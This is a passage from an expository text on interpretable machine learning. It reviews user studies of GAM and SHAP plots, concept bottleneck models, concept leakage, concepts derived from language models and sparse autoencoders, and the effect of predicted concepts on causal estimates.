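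Nearly everybody noticed one problem, but they could recognise it without a plot. The false ages produced a conspicuous spike at 38, much like the dips that missing values cause in medical models, yet most participants did not question it. One GAM user was not sure why age 38 had the strongest influence, but wrote that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

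Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, about half of whom saw the GAM. The researchers asked them what the axes of each graph represented. For plots of a single feature, only 1.9% accurately described the score on the vertical axis, and another 7.5% were partly right. Another 43% just repeated the axis title, and 48% were wrong, often because they took the score for the model's prediction or the actual outcome. This mistake matters because the same score in log odds can mean a large or a tiny change in risk.

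The 1.9% figure probably understates what people knew. It combines GAM and SHAP plots and comes from short written answers, and someone who writes "score" may still know that higher means more likely. Kaur and colleagues admit they found it hard to tell a general understanding from a deeper one. On multiple-choice questions about reading the graphs, the GAM group did better than the SHAP group and reported less mental effort. So GAM plots were easier to read than SHAP plots, the main alternative, even though few people could explain what the plots measured.

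The researchers showed some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready. People with more machine learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

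### Do transparent models help people notice errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most with the help of a linear model and a control group without one. The researchers varied only whether the model used two or eight features and whether people saw its coefficients. For each flat, those with the model guessed its prediction, saw the real one, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

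People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. All the groups with a model did better than the control group, but on average they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

The last two flats were unusual. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the invented flat than people who could not, and they made larger errors in estimating the price of the real one. An experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole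 United States gave much the same results.

This is the kind of error an additive model makes when it lacks an interaction. A shape plot for bathrooms would look sensible, since more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. To catch the mistake, a reader has to notice the flat's odd combination of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from doing so, and their later experiments support this. People corrected the model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. When a message pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly disappeared.

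Because participants were assigned at random, the presentation clearly caused these differences. It is less clear how far the results apply to GAMs, because the participants were not estate agents, the models had straight lines instead of curves, and the evidence on errors comes from only two flats, one of which had no true price. The participants also judged one flat after another, which is a different task from studying a model for weeks before anybody uses it. For doctors who would see the plots during a consultation, the experiments suggest asking for their own judgment first and flagging patients with unusual combinations of features.

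A later experiment is closer to the work of model builders. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners the same census task, again with false ages of 38 and education recorded twice. One group had an ordinary boosted-tree model and had to write code for any explanation. Other groups had ready-made EBM or SHAP plots, or interactive tools built on similar models.

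People with ready-made plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without them, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

Part of the difference in time is the time it takes to write code. The group without plots also had the hardest task. The researchers provided hints to keep people from giving up, but if some did, the remaining group would have been more capable. The main result combines EBM and SHAP plots, so it does not show how much EBM plots alone reduced accuracy. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that adding a page of shape plots can only help. People who have to explore the data themselves may learn things they would not look for in a finished graph.

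### Do readers take the curves as causal?

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether people read shape plots as causal. In the experiments on flats and incomes, participants answered questions about the model, the data and the prices, but none about what would happen if somebody changed a feature. Zytek and colleagues leave causality out of their list of properties because they think it needs a separate discussion.

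There are some indirect signs that readers interpret features causally. The screener who could not imagine that missing dates of birth were "protective" was using a causal word for a feature that only lowers a prediction. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a high income, because they are more likely to inherit. Another found that the charts made "actual sense", although the researchers had rearranged the feature names. Both participants were looking at SHAP charts, and we can't tell from a few remarks how common such reasoning is. But people who can explain a scrambled chart to themselves would probably find an explanation for a confounded curve too.

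Experts also offer causal explanations, sometimes with good reason. Caruana and colleagues say that their readmission model is not causal and that human experts have to infer the causes. From one patient's large doses of amoxicillin, they infer that the patient has an infection that may not be responding to antibiotics. This may well be right, but they don't report checking it against the patient's records.

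The available controlled experiments tested members of the public and machine learning practitioners. The child-welfare and hospital projects involved domain experts but included no controlled comparison. Doctors might do better than data scientists at spotting an implausible curve, as they did with asthma in the 1990s, but worse at interpreting log odds.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show doctors the temperature plot of a pneumonia model and ask what the model would predict for an otherwise identical patient at 37 °C, and then what would happen to the patient's risk if a drug brought her temperature down to 37 °C. Doctors who read both answers off the curve would be treating it as causal. Showing half of the doctors a warning that the curves show only associations would test whether such warnings work.

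## Experiments in which networks supply the features

A radiologist doesn't judge a knee X-ray pixel by pixel. She looks for bone spurs and narrowed joints, and a GAM could use these as features if somebody supplied them. Several research groups have trained deep networks to do that and have put a linear or additive model on top. For a quantity such as the severity of arthritis, the combined model is

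$$y = \beta_0 + f_1\big(c_1(x)\big) + f_2\big(c_2(x)\big) + \dots + f_m\big(c_m(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the raw image, $c_j(x)$ is the network's score for the $j$-th named feature, or *concept*, and $f_j$ is a shape function. A reader can plot every $f_j$ and look up every score for a given image, but she cannot see how the network $c_j$ turns pixels into the score. BagNet has a similar split between readable and unreadable parts, but its patches have no names. With named concepts, a doctor can at least compare the score for "bone spur" with what she sees in the X-ray.

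### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known version is the *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested it on two collections of images. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, in which radiologists had graded the arthritis from 0 to 3 and assessed ten concepts such as bone spurs and calcification. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

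They trained the two steps in three ways. An *independent* model learns the final step from the true concept values. A *sequential* model first learns to predict the concepts, then trains the final step on those predictions. A *joint* model trains both steps at once and minimises

$$\text{error on the outcome} + \lambda \cdot \text{error on the concepts}$$

so it can sacrifice some accuracy on the concepts if that improves the final prediction.

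| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because that network was also trained with the concept labels. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models performed practically as well as that network. On the birds, their accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower with joint training and about 8 points lower with the other methods.

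The X-ray result is partly due to the task, since radiologists use these very concepts to assign the grade. With a good set of concepts, a model may also need less data. The sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the X-rays as the ordinary network did with all of them. For a simple linear case with $d$ inputs and $k$ concepts, Koh and colleagues derive a bound on the error that comes from having limited data:

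$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the ordinary model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the outcome. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and $r = 0.1$, the bottleneck model's excess error is at most 10% of the ordinary model's. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, the bound rises to about 50%.

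### Correcting a concept by hand

If the network predicts a bone spur where the radiologist sees only an artefact, she can change that one value and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird models, but accuracy didn't rise much until several concepts had been corrected.

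These results are less encouraging for additive models because the final step of the X-ray model was a small neural network, and corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear step. Accuracy before any correction stayed about the same. They could not explain why corrections helped less. The grade may depend on combinations of concepts, which a linear step cannot use even when the concept values are exact. A GAM would have the same difficulty, though a GA2M might not.

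The attribute labels for the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the values that most birds of that species had. A correction therefore gives the model the typical value for the right species, which a person who doesn't know the species could not always supply. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic for that reason.

A test with altered backgrounds gives better evidence that concepts can help. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then swapped the scenery for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the test birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. The same wing colour occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so a bottleneck model is less likely to learn to infer it from the scenery. Koh and colleagues wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this benefit.

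### Additive models of predicted bird attributes

The bird models already had a linear final step. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replaced the straight lines with curves. To keep the model small, they build every curve from the same set of basis functions:

$$f_j(c_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} a_{jk}\, h_k(c_j)$$

One neural network learns all 100 functions $h_k$, and only the weights $a_{jk}$ are specific to each feature. The curves also vary less between training runs than those of neural additive models. On California house prices, the average spread over 100 random starts was 0.20, compared with 0.99 for neural additive models. However, models that share a basis could also make the same mistake across runs.

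Radenovic and colleagues compared several models on bird photographs from CUB and from a harder iNaturalist collection with 1,486 species. A deep network and a set of linear classifiers scored the photographs for 278 attributes, such as orange legs and striped wings, and the models took these scores as input.

| Model of the 278 scores | Correct on CUB | Correct on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% |
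| Neural additive model | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| Neural basis model | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural basis model with all pairs | 77.7% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 76.8% | 45.8% |

The additive model matches the neural network on CUB, and with pair terms it is slightly ahead on both collections. But the "ordinary neural network" in the last row also starts from the 278 scores. The network that Koh and colleagues trained directly on the pixels got 82.5% of the CUB birds right. This suggests that using the scores instead of the pixels loses 5 or 6 percentage points, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks. Radenovic and colleagues suggest using their models in place of black-box deep networks, but their bird experiments support this only for the last step, since a deep network still has to compute the scores from the picture.

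The amount to read is a problem here too. All species share the 278 curves, but each species multiplies them by its own weights, which makes 55,600 weights on CUB and 413,108 on iNaturalist. The version with all pairs also has 38,503 heat maps. On iNaturalist, the scores are also hard to check, because the attribute classifiers learned only from CUB and the iNaturalist photographs have no labels showing where a bird's parts are.

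If every attribute were simply present or absent, curves would have no advantage over straight lines, as with the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. The gain of 2 to 3 points over the linear model must therefore come from differences of degree in the scores, such as 0.85 versus 0.97 for "striped wings". Such a difference may reflect how clear the stripes are, how sure the network is, or something unrelated to stripes.

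### How a score comes to mean more than its name

*Leakage* occurs when a concept score carries information about the outcome that the concept itself does not. Take an invented model that has to tell crows from blackbirds, with "black wings" as one of its concepts:

1. Both species have black wings, so the true value is "yes" for every bird and cannot help to tell them apart.
2. The network is surer about large birds, whose wings fill more of the picture. It gives crows scores of around 0.97 and blackbirds around 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.5 it is right every time, so its measured accuracy for the concept is 100%.
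3. The final model trains on the scores and finds that birds above 0.9 are crows. Its shape plot for "black wings" jumps at 0.9.
4. A reader concludes that blacker wings make a crow more likely. The jump is really about size.
5. An expert looks at a blackbird with a score of 0.85, confirms that its wings are black, and corrects the score to 1. The model now calls it a crow.

The shape plot still shows exactly how the model uses the score, but the name on its horizontal axis is wrong. Curves can make this problem worse than straight lines do, because a curve can pick out any narrow range of scores in which one species happens to be common.

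Joint training encourages leakage, because the network can lower its total error by encoding extra useful information in the scores, but leakage also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed all fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits. They then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer was "no" for every image, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network, which saw only the two scores, still made this distinction correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

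The first network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so training did not reward it for encoding them in its scores. The scores varied with the shape of the digit. In particular, they followed the direction in which the images differ most from one another, and a classifier that uses only position along this direction is right 86% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images, leak information in this way, and that the leakage grows with the number of concepts.

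### When a concept is missing

Leakage increases when the listed concepts do not determine the outcome. Mahinpei and colleagues simulated an outcome that is positive when at least two of three independent concepts are present, then gave the bottleneck only two of them. Someone who knew the true values of those two could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. An extra, unnamed slot in the bottleneck did not reliably absorb the missing information. The final step also overstated the importance of one concept, the kind of mistake a reader of shape plots would repeat.

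Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect in the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept at a time and compared each with a model given that concept's true value.

| Source of the concept values | Typical error with one concept | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
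| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

A joint model with any one of the ten concepts was nearly as accurate as a joint model with all ten, so its score for that concept was mostly a prediction of the grade. The independent models predicted the grade about as well as the true concept did, as they should.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even in independent models. The researchers concede that the maps may be unreliable, but there is a plausible explanation for the results. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. Its score for wing pattern would then partly measure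 how well the bird matches a species.

A GAM can suffer from leakage even when no concept is missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) lists a final step of the wrong form among the causes of leakage, and an additive final step has the wrong form whenever concepts interact. In the earlier example of the hallway lamp with two switches, a GAM of the true switch positions does no better than guessing. If a network reads the positions from a photograph and trains jointly with the GAM, the network can lower the error by shifting the score for one switch slightly according to the position of the other. The model would then look additive only because the interaction had moved into the network, which nobody can read.

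### Measuring leakage

Accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare how much a score and the true concept tell us about the outcome:

$$\text{leakage of concept } j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_j;\, y) - I(c_j;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and $I(\hat c_j; y)$ is how much knowing the score reduces it. A second measure shows whether the scores for a pair of concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. In an additive model, this leakage would add to concurvity.

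Their most striking comparison is between two models of simple computer-generated scenes. Both predicted every concept and every outcome correctly. When a simulated expert replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts, one model was as accurate as a final step trained on true concepts, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and the damage done by such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest on pictures of skin lesions, the only medical dataset.

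A low score on such a measure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the leakage of four designs, each trained once. An energy-based bottleneck model, which scores how well concepts and outcomes fit together, had almost none (0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck). Its concept scores have so little leakage because the model predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts, so curves over those scores would explain very little about its predictions.

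### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to turn every score into a yes or no and to train the final step on true concept values. Parisini and colleagues say that such *hard* models have no leakage by construction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about an image. The disagreement probably comes from differences in how the final step is trained. If it trains on the network's answers, it can exploit a pattern in the network's mistakes, such as missing black wings mainly in blackbirds. Training on the true values prevents this because they don't contain those mistakes.

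Giving more weight to the concepts during joint training (a larger $\lambda$) also reduces leakage, but in experiments by Parisini and colleagues leakage never reached zero, and training often failed when $\lambda$ was very large. Making the scores uncorrelated does not eliminate leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tried a method that does this and could still predict each concept from the scores meant for the others, because uncorrelated quantities can be closely related, as the V-shaped example for concurvity showed.

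Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage directly. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target score of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and add a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target. This discourages the network from giving crows and blackbirds different scores for "black wings". They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about unlisted properties of the image that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts already explain.

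| Images | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

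For the first two rows, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that predict little of the outcome. The ordinary bottleneck was still almost perfectly accurate, so most of its accuracy came from information outside those concepts. The penalty removed this leakage completely. On real photographs, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and removed about a third of the leakage on CUB, half on AwA2 and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. They don't regard the lower accuracy as a defect, because the lost accuracy did not come from the concepts.

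That argument is convincing if someone wants to read or correct the model, but not if accuracy matters most. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes designs with a side channel, which lets the final step use information from the image beyond the concepts. Restricting such models to their concepts can make them much less accurate. In an additive model, the side channel would be one more term without a name, though a reader could at least see its size for each image. But Koh and colleagues point out that it may also contain information about the named concepts, so correcting a concept would no longer change everything that depends on it.

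### Concepts from language models

All these methods need people to label concepts in thousands of images. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes this as one of the main limitations of concept bottleneck models. A language model can instead list attributes that distinguish the classes, in response to questions such as "What does a frog look like?". A second network such as CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, converts both words and images into lists of numbers. The similarity between an image and the phrase "smooth green skin" is then the image's score for that concept. Both the name of a concept and its value can therefore come from a network, without anyone looking at the images.

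In the CIFAR-10 results in the last table, the concepts were 64 attributes from a list that researchers had obtained from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Using them did not reduce accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck classified 73.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 72.1% for a network without concepts. But the predicted attributes were correct only 85% of the time, or about ten wrong attributes per photograph. CIFAR-10 has no attribute labels made by people, so the 85% measures agreement with automatic labels. Even with perfect concept accuracy, the bottleneck's "smooth green skin" attribute could therefore represent something different from what readers understand by the phrase.

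*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifying people as men or women stores the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". A reader of the shape plot would think that the model associates youth with being male. Such leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so the usual test results wouldn't reveal it.

The paper proposes a test for this. It sorts the concepts by their true correlation with the outcome and, starting with the least relevant, compares how well the outcome can be predicted from the learned scores and from the true values of the same concepts. If the scores predict better, they must contain information beyond the concepts. In the digit experiment, the gap would be 19 percentage points. But the test needs true concept values, which people hoped to avoid collecting. Labelling a random sample of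 a few hundred images would be a reasonable compromise, and without one, the concept names are a language model's unverified suggestions.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Instead of starting from a list of names, researchers can look for features that a network has already learned. A *sparse autoencoder* takes the network's internal activity for one input, a list of numbers $a$, and rewrites it as a sum of fixed patterns $d_k$ with strengths $z_k$. Training looks for patterns and strengths that keep

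$$\Big\| a - \sum_k z_k d_k \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

as small as possible. The first part makes the sum resemble the original activity, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so that each input needs only some of the patterns. There are usually more patterns than numbers in $a$. A linear model or a GAM can then use the strengths as features.

A person or a language model names the features afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which each feature is strong and guessing what they have in common. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature can seem to meet this requirement and still fail it. Suppose a feature named "metastasis" is active on 90% of the doctors' notes that mention a metastasis and on 5% of the others. If 2% of all notes mention one,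 only 27% of the notes that activate the feature do. The name looks right to somebody who checks it on notes about metastases, but it is wrong for most of the patients whose predictions the feature affects. A good test of a name therefore has to include ordinary inputs as well as the strongest examples.

Some features cannot be named correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reproduce the network's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every asthmatic in a hospital's notes also has an inhaler, one pattern could represent both. This is another case of concurvity, but it is harder to notice than in a table, where asthma and inhaler use would have separate columns.

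A sparse representation can also contain many concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to build concept bottleneck models for images without concept labels. When it breaks down the network's activity for an image, it searches for the best number of concepts from 650 upwards. At one minute per concept, a person would need almost 11 hours to check 650 concepts for a single image. Even if the final model is linear, a reader would have to rely on a short list of the largest contributions, as in the hospital readmission model with its 4,456 terms.

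These features are more useful for generating ideas than for explaining a finished model. A linear model might show that some unnamed feature of doctors' notes predicts readmission, and researchers could then read the notes, define the property, and have people label the notes for it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* recommends the method for this kind of discovery. If the feature passes these checks, it can be used in a GAM under a verified name.

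### What a reader can correct

The argument for all these models is that people can inspect and correct the final step. Someone can change a concept's score for one patient, or edit a shape function to change the predictions for everyone, as in a GAM trained on tabular data. Neither correction changes the network that computes the scores. If the network mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a bone spur, the radiologist has to correct every affected X-ray, or someone has to label new examples and retrain the network.

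How much this matters depends on where the errors are. In the experiments by Margeloiu and colleagues, the final step had a typical error of 0.16 when given the true values of all ten concepts and 0.44 when given the network's values. About 87% of the squared error therefore came from the network's reading of the X-ray, which has no shape plot. A doctor can catch mistakes in that reading without understanding the network, by looking at the X-ray herself, but only for concepts with a definite right answer, such as whether there is a bone spur. No doctor can tell whether the spur's score should be 0.85 or 0.97.

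A model that people are meant to correct should therefore use concepts that people have labelled, give the final step plain answers or clinical grades instead of fine-grained scores, and train the two steps separately. On the bird photographs, independent training raised the error rate from about 20% to 24%. A user who doesn't want the extra errors can train the steps jointly and still get accurate predictions, but should not trust that the features mean what their names say.

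### Predicted concepts in causal estimates

Correcting a concept is often called an "intervention", but Koh and colleagues specify that it changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction, although making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Using a predicted concept in place of a measured one also makes it harder to estimate a causal effect. In the earlier fever example, a GAM without severity shows a false effect of 10 percentage points. Suppose severity is not on record and a network estimates it from chest X-rays, correctly classifying 90% of severe infections and 90% of mild ones. If half the patients have a fever, an additive model with predicted severity still shows fever raising the risk by 4.6 points, so including the prediction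 removes only a little over half of the confounding.

Errors in the feature of interest usually do the opposite and hide part of a real effect. For example, a network with the same error rates might label a concept that raises a risk by 10 points, with no confounding. If half the patients have the concept, the risk differs by 8 points between patients the network marks "yes" and those it marks "no". If only 5% have it, most of the "yes" answers are false alarms and the difference shrinks to 3.2 points.

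Both calculations assume that the network's mistakes are random, and leakage makes that unlikely. If the severity network were trained jointly to predict death, its score might respond to a breathing tube visible in the X-ray. The score would then partly reflect treatment, which is a consequence of the illness, and including the score could violate the back-door condition. Doctors could label a random sample of X-rays to estimate the error rates, which a statistician could use to correct the result. They would have to check the rates separately for patients with and without a fever, and for those who died and those who survived.
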